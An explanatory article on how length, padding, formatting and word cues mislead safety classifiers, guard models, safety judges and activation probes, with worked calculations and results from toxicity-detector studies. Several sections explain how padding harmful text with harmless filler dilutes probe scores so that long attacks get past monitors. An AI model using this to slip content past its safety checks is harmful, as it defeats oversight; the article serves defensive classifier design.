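# Length, Padding and Formatting as Misleading Cues in Safety Classifiers

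## What does a safety classifier do, and when is a cue spurious?

A safety classifier is an automatic system that labels a prompt or a reply as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer chatbots may use one classifier to check a user's message before the language model answers it, and another to check the answer before the user sees it. Researchers also use classifiers to count how many of a model's replies to a set of test questions are unsafe. Classifiers are useful for both jobs because a popular service or a large benchmark produces more text than people could review.

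A safety classifier's label should depend on what a text means. But the classifier learns from labelled examples, and the harmful ones may also be longer, contain more bullet points, or open with the same stock phrase. A classifier that relies on such a pattern will do well on similar examples but misclassify texts that break it. Length needs particular care because it can change the label in several unrelated ways.

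### What each kind of classifier reads and returns

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. It sorts the defences by technique (fixed rules, small statistical models, or a second language model) and by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. Research on misleading cues mostly concerns four kinds of learned classifier.

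A small fine-tuned text classifier is a neural network that its developers have trained further on labelled examples to do nothing but sort text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, labels a string of text benign or malicious. It is designed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that someone has planted in outside material, such as a web page, for a language model to carry out). The label is based on a score, which in Meta's demonstration is 0.001 for a two-word greeting and 1.000 for a blunt attack. The model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

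Guard models are full language models trained to check the inputs and outputs of another model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one. The model takes a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. Because the verdict is generated text, the score is the probability of that first word. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) added a third label, "controversial", for text on which reasonable policies differ. One variant of Qwen3Guard also scores a reply token by token, so an operator can stop it before it is finished.

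A safety judge scores replies, usually for a benchmark. It typically reads a request together with the reply and returns a verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 language models in this role, calls such judges "the primary way to evaluate safety at scale" now. Some judges are general-purpose models working from a written instruction. Others are guard models, such as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which appear in the literature both as guards and as judges.

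Activation probes do not read text at all. As a language model processes an input, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, its activations, and a probe is a small function trained on those numbers. In the simplest design the probe has one list of weights w. It multiplies w with the activations x of each of the n tokens and averages the results:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Pooling is the rule that turns many token scores into one, here by averaging them. A probe adds very little computation because the monitored model has already computed its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report probes that matched or beat prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the price in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

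### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most of these systems produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags the input. A prompted language model may return only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust. Two rates describe a classifier's performance. Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, or one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

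Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, gave four safety judges the same 100 replies. Human annotators had marked 50 of them harmful and 50 harmless. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Judge | Harmful: flagged | Harmful: missed | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: passed | Unsafe recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 49 | 1 | 6 | 44 | 98% | 12% |
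| Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 2 | 6 | 44 | 96% | 12% |
| HarmBench judge | 44 | 6 | 11 | 39 | 88% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 10% |

ShieldGemma raises the fewest false alarms but misses half of the harmful replies. A classifier that flags too much can look successful if one reports only recall. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven small prompt-injection detectors on legal contracts. Two of them flagged all 510 harmless public contracts, so they would have perfect recall on any attacks planted in those contracts.

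A stricter threshold catches more unsafe content but also flags more safe content. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested one version in both modes, with the same weights, on inputs of about 250 words. Unsafe recall was 87.9 percent in strict mode and 56.5 percent in loose mode, while the false positive rate was 15.3 percent in strict mode and 3.6 percent in loose mode.

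The best threshold depends on how rare harm is. In the test set of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 3.56 percent of 6,998 prompt-and-reply pairs were harmful. If a classifier with WildGuard's rates from the table screened 10,000 pairs with that share of harm, it would flag about 349 of the 356 harmful pairs and about 1,157 harmless ones, so more than three in four flags would be false alarms. A false positive rate that looks tolerable on a balanced test set can therefore be too high in deployment.

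Developers therefore aim for a much lower rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of ordinary chats. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses when choosing their thresholds. The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. In one of Anthropic's designs, a first classifier that uses little compute passes about a tenth of traffic to a better one. Flagging that much is acceptable because a flag at this stage doesn't block anyone. Operators may also want different thresholds for different uses. For example, the routing software in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) allows a stricter rule for financial services than for general chat.

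### Spurious cues and shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. It had learned to classify by position, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that people cared about shape instead. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut because it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

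*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. A correlation between a feature of the input and the label is spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, but a landbird photographed over a lake is still a landbird, so the water is a spurious cue for the type of bird. If the task were to identify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

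For safety classifiers, a spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not make text harmful. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Shortcut learning is learning to predict the label from such a cue instead of from the meaning. A single verb can be a spurious cue. The Qwen Team paired requests to make a bomb with requests to make a cake in its training data so that its guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

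One cue can cause a classifier both to miss harmful prompts and to block harmless ones. Suppose a classifier has learned that long prompts tend to be harmful. A one-line harmful request may score below the threshold, while a harmless thirty-page lease may score above it. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors, because lowering it enough to catch the short request would block even more leases. Both errors may be rare on a test set with the same mix of lengths as the training set.

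Heimann and colleagues tested directly for false alarms. They picked 300 places in the middle of commercial contracts and ran detectors on longer and longer excerpts from each, starting at two tokens. None of the excerpts contained an attack. Two detectors flagged nearly everything once the excerpt reached 16 to 24 tokens. For the first generation of Meta's Prompt Guard, the flag rate dropped by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Most of the others flagged almost nothing at any length. The experiment shows that some verdicts change with length, but it cannot quite prove that the detectors are responding to length itself, because longer excerpts also contain more words.

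### Three ways in which length changes a verdict

A detector may flag a harmful paragraph by itself but miss it inside a forty-page document. Three different mechanisms can cause this failure, and each needs a different fix, so calling it "length bias" does not identify the cause.

A safety classifier can learn to associate length with a label, which is a form of shortcut learning. For example, a detector trained on long jailbreaks and short everyday questions flags a long, innocent cover letter. If the jailbreaks had been short and the everyday questions long, the detector would be too lenient with long texts. Because the detector learned the association from its training data, the repair starts there.

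Dilution occurs when added harmless text lowers the harmful share of an input. For example, a probe that averages over tokens flags a harmful paragraph alone but not after someone pastes it into an encyclopedia article. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens scores +4, each harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With 20 harmless tokens added, the average is +1.5, and the probe flags the input. With 980 added, the average is −0.9, and the input passes, even though every harmful token has kept its score and the probe has learned nothing about length. Dilution can be severe in practice, as in Kramár and colleagues' tests, where an averaging probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones.

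The remaining mechanism is a fixed reading window, which means that long inputs must be cut or split before they are scored. If the software cuts out a harmful passage to make a prompt fit, the classifier never receives it. In the setup described in *Rapid Response* (2024), Llama Guard 2 had room for 8,192 tokens, and the software removed the middle of anything longer. Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning each one. This covers all the text, but a boundary may divide a harmful passage, and each extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless segments, independently of one another, and the operator blocks any document with a flagged segment, a harmless document of 50 segments has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, of being blocked.

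Experiments can separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length. Chen and colleagues lengthened harmful samples either by surrounding them with harmless encyclopedia text or by repeating the harmful text, which makes the input longer without diluting it. Average unsafe recall fell by about 51 percentage points with the harmless filler and by about 18 with repetition, which suggests that dilution is the main cause and that length itself has a smaller effect. The 18-point drop may understate the effect of length, because repeating harmful text also gives the classifier more evidence of harm.

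Heimann and colleagues instead scored each planted instruction twice, once alone and once inside a contract. When a detector flagged the instruction alone but missed it in the contract, they attribute the miss to dilution. But many instructions in legal wording scored below the threshold even alone, so length did not cause those misses.

### When length carries real information

Harmful and harmless prompts can differ in length even if no dataset builder introduced the difference. *Do Anything Now* (2023) reports that, among prompts gathered from public use, jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the average for regular ones. Many of those jailbreaks were also similar in meaning to ordinary role-playing prompts, which made the two hard to tell apart by content. Models are especially prone to shortcuts when, as here, the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one.

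A prompt's length gives real but limited information about whether it is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt of a given length is harmful are the prior odds multiplied by how much more common that length is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. If 3.56 percent of prompts are harmful, and long prompts are twice as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones, then a long prompt has a 6.9 percent chance of being harmful. That might justify checking it more carefully, but would hardly justify blocking it.

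The factor of two in that calculation describes a particular population of users at a particular time. Anyone writing a prompt can easily make it longer or shorter by adding or removing harmless sentences, without changing what it asks for. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that even among jailbreak prompts, length varies widely with the attacker's strategy. Ordinary users can break the correlation too. Kramár and colleagues built harmless test prompts that imitate programmers pasting whole codebases into a chat. These averaged more than 900,000 tokens, over a thousand times the length of the average jailbreak prompt of 2023.

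## How can training data teach a classifier that length or layout signals harm?

To train a safety classifier, developers collect labelled examples and adjust the model's weights until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, write the usual objective as an average over the n training examples:

average loss = (ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)) / n

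Here x is a text, y is its label, f(x) is the classifier's prediction, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier reached its prediction. If harmful examples tend to be longer, using length lowers the average loss, so training pushes the classifier to use it. As with the stars and moons, testing on examples from the same collection won't reveal this reliance on length.

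### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 500 harmful prompts, of which 80 percent are long, and 500 harmless prompts, of which 10 percent are long.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 |

A rule that flags every long prompt and passes every short one classifies 400 + 450 = 850 of the 1,000 prompts correctly, or 85 percent, without using any of their words.

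The classifier learns this rule early in training. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, each step changes a feature's weight in proportion to the total error on the texts that have the feature. At the start, the classifier gives every prompt a 50 percent chance of being harmful, so it is off by 0.5 on each. The 400 long harmful prompts push the weight for length up and the 50 long harmless ones push it down, for a net push of 350 × 0.5 = 175. A phrase that does indicate a harmful request, but occurs in only 40 of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, gets a push of 40 × 0.5 = 20. The weight for length therefore starts growing almost nine times as fast. Every text has a length, but any one sign of harm is likely to be rare because harmful requests come in many forms.

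Once the classifier has fitted length, it also learns less from the phrase. It gives long prompts an 89 percent chance of being harmful and short ones 18 percent. If 32 of the 40 prompts with the phrase are long, the classifier is already nearly right about them, and the push on the phrase's weight falls from 20 to about 10. Most of the remaining push comes from the 8 short prompts. If all harmful prompts were long and all harmless ones short, the push would shrink towards zero as the classifier became more confident, and the phrase would end up with little weight. Neural networks build their own features and are much harder to analyse, but they minimise the same kind of loss.

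A classifier can also use length alongside meaning. Long prompts are 80/10 = 8 times as common among the harmful examples as among the harmless ones, and short prompts are 20/90 = 0.22 times as common. If the training data are representative, the classifier should multiply the odds of harm by these likelihood ratios. Making a short prompt long without changing what it asks for therefore multiplies the odds by 8 ÷ (20/90) = 36, which adds about 3.6 to the log-odds. That is enough to raise the estimated chance of harm from 14 percent to 86 percent.

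Now suppose the developer deploys the classifier in a product where people paste in reports and code, so that 60 percent of harmless prompts are long. In training, the length-only rule flagged 50 of the 500 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 10 percent. In this product, it flags 60 percent of harmless prompts. The likelihood ratio for a long prompt has dropped from 8 to 80/60 = 1.33, so length is very weak evidence of harm, but the classifier still gives it the same weight as in training.

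The effect on harmful prompts depends on whether the training data associates length with harm or with harmlessness. Suppose instead that 10 percent of the harmful prompts the developer collected were long, compared with 80 percent of the harmless ones. The length evidence would then change sign, to −2.08 for a long prompt and +1.50 for a short one. The table below adds this to the content evidence for a harmful prompt whose content scores +1.0 and a harmless one whose content scores −1.0. Adding the two is exact if length and content are independent within each class. The classifier flags any prompt whose total is above 0.

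| Training data | Prompt | Score if short | Score if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mostly long | Harmful | −0.5, missed | +3.1, flagged |
| Harmful mostly long | Harmless | −2.5, passed | +1.1, false alarm |
| Harmful mostly short | Harmful | +2.5, flagged | −1.1, missed |
| Harmful mostly short | Harmless | +0.5, false alarm | −3.1, passed |

If a classifier has learned that long prompts are harmful, making a harmful prompt longer raises the prompt's harm score. A learned length cue helps a longer harmful prompt pass only if the harmful training examples were shorter than the harmless ones. In either case, the added text can still lower the score by diluting the harmful content.

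### How far length can displace meaning

Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) ran an early and extreme test in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*. They had met the problem while trying to predict which insurance claims would become very costly, because the files on those claims differed in length from ordinary ones. For the test they used public datasets, including Amazon and Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. They removed reviews from the training data until every negative review was longer than a cutoff (92 tokens for Amazon) and every positive one was shorter. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, to tell the two apart.

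The model scored 100 percent on test reviews with the same length pattern and 0 percent on reviews with the pattern reversed. The same model trained on the original Amazon data scored 95.1 and 94.1 percent on these two test sets, so the reversed reviews were not unusually hard to classify. Three other models, including a larger RoBERTa, also got almost every reversed Yelp review wrong.

Real datasets seldom separate so cleanly, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also let the lengths of the two classes overlap to different degrees:

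| Overlap in length between classes | Amazon, same pattern | Amazon, reversed | Yelp, same pattern | Yelp, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data (92% and 88%) | 95% | 94% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

As the overlap shrinks, accuracy rises on reviews that follow the training pattern and falls sharply on reviews that reverse it. A developer who tested only on the first kind would think the model was improving. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the trend is the same on both datasets and far too large to be chance.

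Baillargeon and Lamontagne trained one part of the network at a time to find where it picks up length. Training only the layer that turns tokens and their positions into numbers produced no length bias. Training only the middle layers, which combine information across the text, reproduced the full effect, with 100 percent on the same pattern and 0 percent on the reversed one. Training only the final classification layer gave 98 and 51 percent. This last result matters for classifiers that add a small trained layer to a fixed language model, because the fixed model's output already carries information about length.

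Their simplest remedy was to delete all training examples outside the range of lengths that both classes shared. With 25 percent overlap, this raised accuracy on the full Amazon test set from 60.0 to 94.7 percent. The model needed few examples because it had already learned a good deal about language. The method can't work if the lengths don't overlap. They also tried using a language model to lengthen short examples and shorten long ones. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 64.5 to 79.1 percent when the original overlap was 25 percent, but lowered it from 94.4 to 86.6 percent when the overlap was 80 percent.

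Grunenwald and colleagues tested a less extreme cue, on descriptions of films that were either thrillers or romances. In one half of the training data, 70 percent of the examples were long romances or short thrillers, and in the other half 90 percent were. They kept a small language model fixed and trained one layer on top of it. The classifier scored 79.4 percent on new descriptions with a similar mix, but 20.9 percent on a test set containing only short romances and long thrillers. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. When the researchers trained the same layer with a penalty on cues whose strength differed between the two halves, accuracy on that test set rose to 70.1 percent. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to identify the genre in most cases, but ordinary training had given that information too little weight.

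A classifier relies more on a misleading cue when the meaning of the text predicts the label less clearly. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by corrupting some of the training labels. The film classifier scored 54.2 percent on the reversed descriptions without corruption, 38.4 percent at a noise rate of 10 percent, and 12.6 percent at a noise rate of 25 percent. Length did less damage when the task was to sort news articles into four topics, probably because words such as team names or share prices identify a topic so well. Accuracy on that task fell from 92.6 to 75.6 percent. In another experiment, classifiers used biographies to tell two professions apart, with gender as the misleading cue. After the researchers reversed that cue, classifiers trained in the ordinary way averaged 58.4 percent on pairs of very different professions and 28.3 percent on similar ones.

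Safety data probably resemble the harder cases, because a harmful and a harmless prompt may share a topic and most of their words. People also disagree about borderline examples, which acts like label noise.

### Length biases from examples in the prompt

A safety judge can pick up the same bias without any training. Developers often build one by giving a general-purpose language model an instruction and a few labelled examples, a method called in-context learning. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models learn a length bias from such examples. They used five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and seven two-label datasets. The tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, did not concern safety.

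In one experiment, researchers gave each model 16 examples, the eight longest from one class and the eight shortest from the other. In one dataset of sentence pairs, the long examples averaged about 84 tokens and the short ones about 28. The researchers then sorted the test items into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each class in each group. Accuracy was lower on items whose length did not match the examples of their own class. The accuracy gap between short and long items was smaller when the examples were chosen at random.

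The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and tended to grow as Schoch and Ji added more, up to 32. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce it. Model size had no consistent effect, but they tested only models up to 6.7 billion parameters, and current judges are often far larger.

Examples in the prompt could also counteract a model's existing bias. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on 200 examples with a strong length pattern, then gave them 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt, which largely removed the bias. Sixteen examples with the opposite pattern worked less well because the models adopted the opposite bias. Anyone writing a prompt for a safety judge should therefore vary the lengths of both the safe and the unsafe examples. It would be easy to link length to harm by accident, for instance by illustrating "unsafe"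 with long jailbreaks and "safe" with one-line questions.

### Do real collections differ in length by label?

Baillargeon and Lamontagne write that few public datasets have the problem, but they did not examine collections of attacks. JailbreakDB, which Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) assembled from published sources for *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models*, contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts and 1,094,122 harmless ones. The jailbreaks have an average length of 1,304 and the harmless prompts 653, when each source's average is weighted by its number of prompts. The statistics have no stated unit, but it is almost certainly characters, since the jailbreaks from *Do Anything Now* average 2,681 in JailbreakDB and averaged 555 tokens in the original study.

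The twofold difference depends heavily on a few sources. TrickLLM supplies 9 percent of the jailbreak prompts but 42 percent of their total text, and without it the jailbreak average drops to 829. The harmless average depends just as much on one large source, and drops to 426 without it. The table shows how widely the sources vary. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of bare harmful requests, while FuzzLLM and TrickLLM wrap requests in templates.

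| Source | Label | Prompts | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Jailbreak | 515 | 73 |
| HarmBench | Jailbreak | 411 | 88 |
| ReNeLLM | Jailbreak | 125,494 | 548 |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreak | 134,778 | 648 |
| FuzzLLM | Jailbreak | 62,136 | 1,758 |
| TrickLLM | Jailbreak | 40,245 | 6,085 |
| Shortest source with over 10,000 prompts | Harmless | 42,022 | 86 |
| Second-largest source | Harmless | 181,505 | 410 |
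| Largest source | Harmless | 494,829 | 927 |
| Longest source | Harmless | 16,989 | 1,552 |

Jailbreak prompts are longer on average than harmless ones, but two thirds of them come from sources whose average length is below 653, the average for harmless prompts. A developer could therefore easily build a training set that links harm to either long or short prompts. If they combined AdvBench with the largest harmless source, the harmful prompts would average about a thirteenth of the length of the harmless ones. If they combined TrickLLM with the shortest harmless source in the table, the harmful prompts would be about 70 times as long. Classifiers trained on these two sets could classify the same prompt in opposite ways.

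Average prompt lengths don't show how well a classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts by length alone, because that depends on how much the lengths in the two classes overlap. A few very long prompts can double one class's average even if most prompts in both classes are about equally long. A developer can check how well length predicts the label by training a classifier on length alone and measuring its accuracy.

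### How layout enters in the same way

Harmful and harmless training examples often come from different sources, so any formatting that distinguishes the sources can predict the label. For example, a developer might take harmless texts from an e-mail archive and harmful ones from a list of jailbreaks. The e-mails begin with lines for sender, date and subject. Chat logs have role markers showing whether the user or the assistant is speaking, programming datasets are full of code blocks, and automatically generated attacks may repeat the same template thousands of times. If every text from a source has the same label, a classifier can recognise the source from its layout and get the label right without working out what the text means.

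Developers can also add such marks when they merge datasets. If they store one source with role markers and another as plain text, the markers will distinguish the two sources even if the original texts looked alike.

Layout can be a stronger cue than length, because texts from different sources usually overlap in length, but a header or template may occur in only one source. Suppose that 300 of the 500 harmless prompts in the worked example have e-mail headers, but only one of the 500 harmful prompts does. The likelihood ratio for a header is then 0.002/0.6, or 1/300, which lowers the log-odds of harm by 5.7, whereas a long prompt raised them by only 2.1. A classifier that had fully learned this cue would miss most harmful e-mails, and its developer would be unlikely to notice because the test set would contain almost no harmful e-mails.

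Grunenwald and colleagues show that text classifiers readily learn cues unrelated to the task. They inserted neutral words into film descriptions, "pine" for one genre and "ash" for the other, before common words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word matched the label 70 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other. Accuracy was 81.2 percent when the test data followed the training pattern and 14.7 percent when the inserted word was always the one associated with the wrong genre. However, the inserted words appeared throughout the text, which made them easier for a classifier to detect than a single header would be.

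Another of their experiments is more like the e-mail case, because a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, much as the choice of source influences both the label and the layout. Reversing the link between the hidden variable and the word lowered accuracy from 86.2 to 24.4 percent on news topics, but only from 74.0 to 62.2 percent on film genres. A mark that identifies the source will therefore not always dominate a classifier's predictions.

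Layout can carry real information too. A request to write malicious software may well contain code, and a prompt injection may arrive in an e-mail. But how often code or an e-mail header accompanies harm differs between products. Equalising length across the labels would not remove the header cue, since a short e-mail still has a header. An evaluator can check whether a classifier relies on layout cues by testing it on examples from a source that was absent from its training data.

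## Which surface cues have toxicity detectors learned?

Toxicity detectors, which websites use to find rude or hateful comments, were the first safety classifiers that researchers studied closely for spurious cues. Most of the cues they found are words: names of social groups, swear words and markers of dialect. The studies from 2018 to 2023 tested models that are now old, but they also tested the obvious fixes, most of which only partly worked.

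### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built a detector for the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It learned from 127,820 comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early versions gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data:

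| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

In their test set, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, a comment containing "gay" had about a 58 percent chance of being toxic, six times the overall rate. A detector that flagged every such comment would have been right more often than not, so training would have rewarded it for treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

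Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the terms that were overrepresented in toxic comments. They assumed the passages were harmless, and 99.5 percent of the 1,000 they checked were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the average for the whole dataset. The published percentages imply that about 370 of 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic, so that word alone would have needed roughly 3,200 of the 4,620 passages they added. The Qwen Team applied a similar idea to a guard model by pairing bomb and cake requests.

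Dixon and colleagues also balanced each range of comment lengths separately, which they found "especially important". Toxic comments tended to be shorter than harmless ones, and the detector, a convolutional neural network, was sensitive to length. If all the added passages had been long, the network could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts while still treating it as a sign of toxicity in short ones.

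To measure the bias, they filled toxic and harmless sentence templates with different identity terms, which gave 77,000 test phrases. They then compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate and added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = |FPR − FPR₁| + |FPR − FPR₂| + …

This sum fell by 29 percent, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. The corresponding sum for false negatives fell from 36.73 to 30.73, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

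The experiment leaves the role of length unclear because Dixon and colleagues did not report a model trained with the same kind of additions but without balanced lengths. In their survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) add that Dixon and colleagues did not check whether the added text introduced new biases.

### A cue reversed instead of removed

Adding too many harmless examples can create a new misleading cue. If Jigsaw had added 10,000 harmless passages containing "gay", only about 3.5 percent of the training texts with that word would have been toxic. That is well below the average of 9.6 percent, so the word would have become evidence that a comment is harmless.

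Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found a reversed cue of this kind in a toxicity detector. They compared two detectors built on BERT, a 2018 language model. The first treated identity terms as evidence of toxicity. Developers had trained the second to avoid this, using a method from Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Each detector computes hundreds of internal features and combines them in a final layer. Wong and colleagues replaced that layer with one that used only a few features, then listed the words that activated each feature most strongly.

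In the first detector, identity terms made up 27 percent of the words listed for features that indicated toxicity. In the second, they no longer appeared among those words but made up 43 percent of the words for features that indicated harmlessness. The second detector's original final layer had the same fault, though it was harder to see there. Early studies, including this one, found that harmless additions could lower a toxic comment's score.

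A test that checks only for false alarms on harmless comments about minorities would miss a reversed cue, because the detector would readily let those comments through. The detector would, however, be more likely to miss toxic comments about the same groups. Wong and colleagues did not determine whether too many harmless examples had caused the reversal.

### Swear words

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several repairs on 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 were toxic. They sorted suspect words into three groups: harmless identity terms, slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups, and swear words. For each group they calculated the Pearson correlation between the toxic label and the presence of such a word. For two yes-or-no variables, this is:

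r = (p(word and toxic) − p(word) × p(toxic)) / √(p(word) × (1 − p(word)) × p(toxic) × (1 − p(toxic)))

The correlation (r) between a type of word and toxicity is 0 if the words are equally common in toxic and harmless tweets, and 1 if they appear in every toxic tweet and no harmless one. It was 0.04 for identity terms, 0.26 for slurs and 0.67 for swear words. The figure for identity terms is low partly because they are rare. They appeared in about 4 percent of tweets, so r would have been only about 0.28 even if all of those tweets had been toxic.

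Two of the repairs, AFLite and DataMaps, filter the data, and here each kept a third of it. AFLite repeatedly discards examples that very simple classifiers get right, because those examples are likely to contain shortcuts. DataMaps sorts examples into easy, ambiguous and hard, based on how confident a model is about them during training and how much that confidence varies. The third repair, LMixin, changes the training. It trains two models together, one on only the suspect words and one on the whole tweet. Training then rewards the second model less for learning what the first can already predict, and the developers discard the first model afterwards.

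| Training of the detector | r, identity terms | r, swear words | False positives, identity terms | False positives, swear words | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.04 | 0.67 | 10.2% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| Random third | 0.03 | 0.67 | 9.3% | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 0.04 | 0.60 | 11.3% | 68.0% | 93.9% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.01 | 0.58 | 7.4% | 64.4% | 94.3% |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.01 | 0.58 | 6.3% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
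| DataMaps, easy | 0.08 | 0.77 | 5.9% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| LMixin, swear words | – | – | 14.0% | 43.7% | 89.7% |
| LMixin, all three groups | – | – | 11.2% | 44.6% | 90.4% |

Every filtered detector still flagged at least 60 percent of harmless tweets with swear words. LMixin lowered that rate to about 44 percent, but it also reduced overall accuracy by about four points and flagged harmless uses of identity terms more often. For slurs, false positive rates stayed between 71 and 86 percent. The published values are consistent with a sample of only 14 harmless tweets, so the differences between methods mean little.

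Training on data with a weaker correlation did not reliably produce a less biased detector. Among the detectors trained on filtered data, the one trained on the easy subset raised the fewest false alarms, even though that subset had the strongest correlations. That detector also missed more toxic tweets with identity terms than the detector trained on all the data.

Swear words also help predict toxicity. In *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that more than 90 percent of the tweets with certain common swear words, in the same dataset, were labeled toxic. A detector that ignores these words therefore loses accuracy. Their method estimates what the detector would predict from the suspect words alone and subtracts that from its full prediction, which preserves what the words contribute in context. This reduced false positives on identity terms from 10.2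 to 3.8 percent with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but the detector still flagged 58.5 percent of harmless tweets with swear words.

### Dialect and wrong labels

Some cues come from mistakes in the labels. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2019 in which detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. It also cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic. A developer cannot correct these mistakes by balancing or reweighting the examples, because the labels stay wrong.

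Zhou and colleagues tried changing the labels. They took tweets in African American English that were labelled toxic and had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, translate them into a dialect more typical of white Americans. If a detector judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. When the researchers checked a sample of 50 changes, they agreed with 84 percent of them.

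Relabelling reduced false positives on tweets in African American English from 16.8 to 12.7 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for the best filter and 16.1 percent for LMixin. On a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race, the original detector flagged 12.6 percent of tweets by African American authors and 7.2 percent of those by white authors. After relabelling, the figures were 10.6 and 6.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues warn against using machine translation this way in practice and recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

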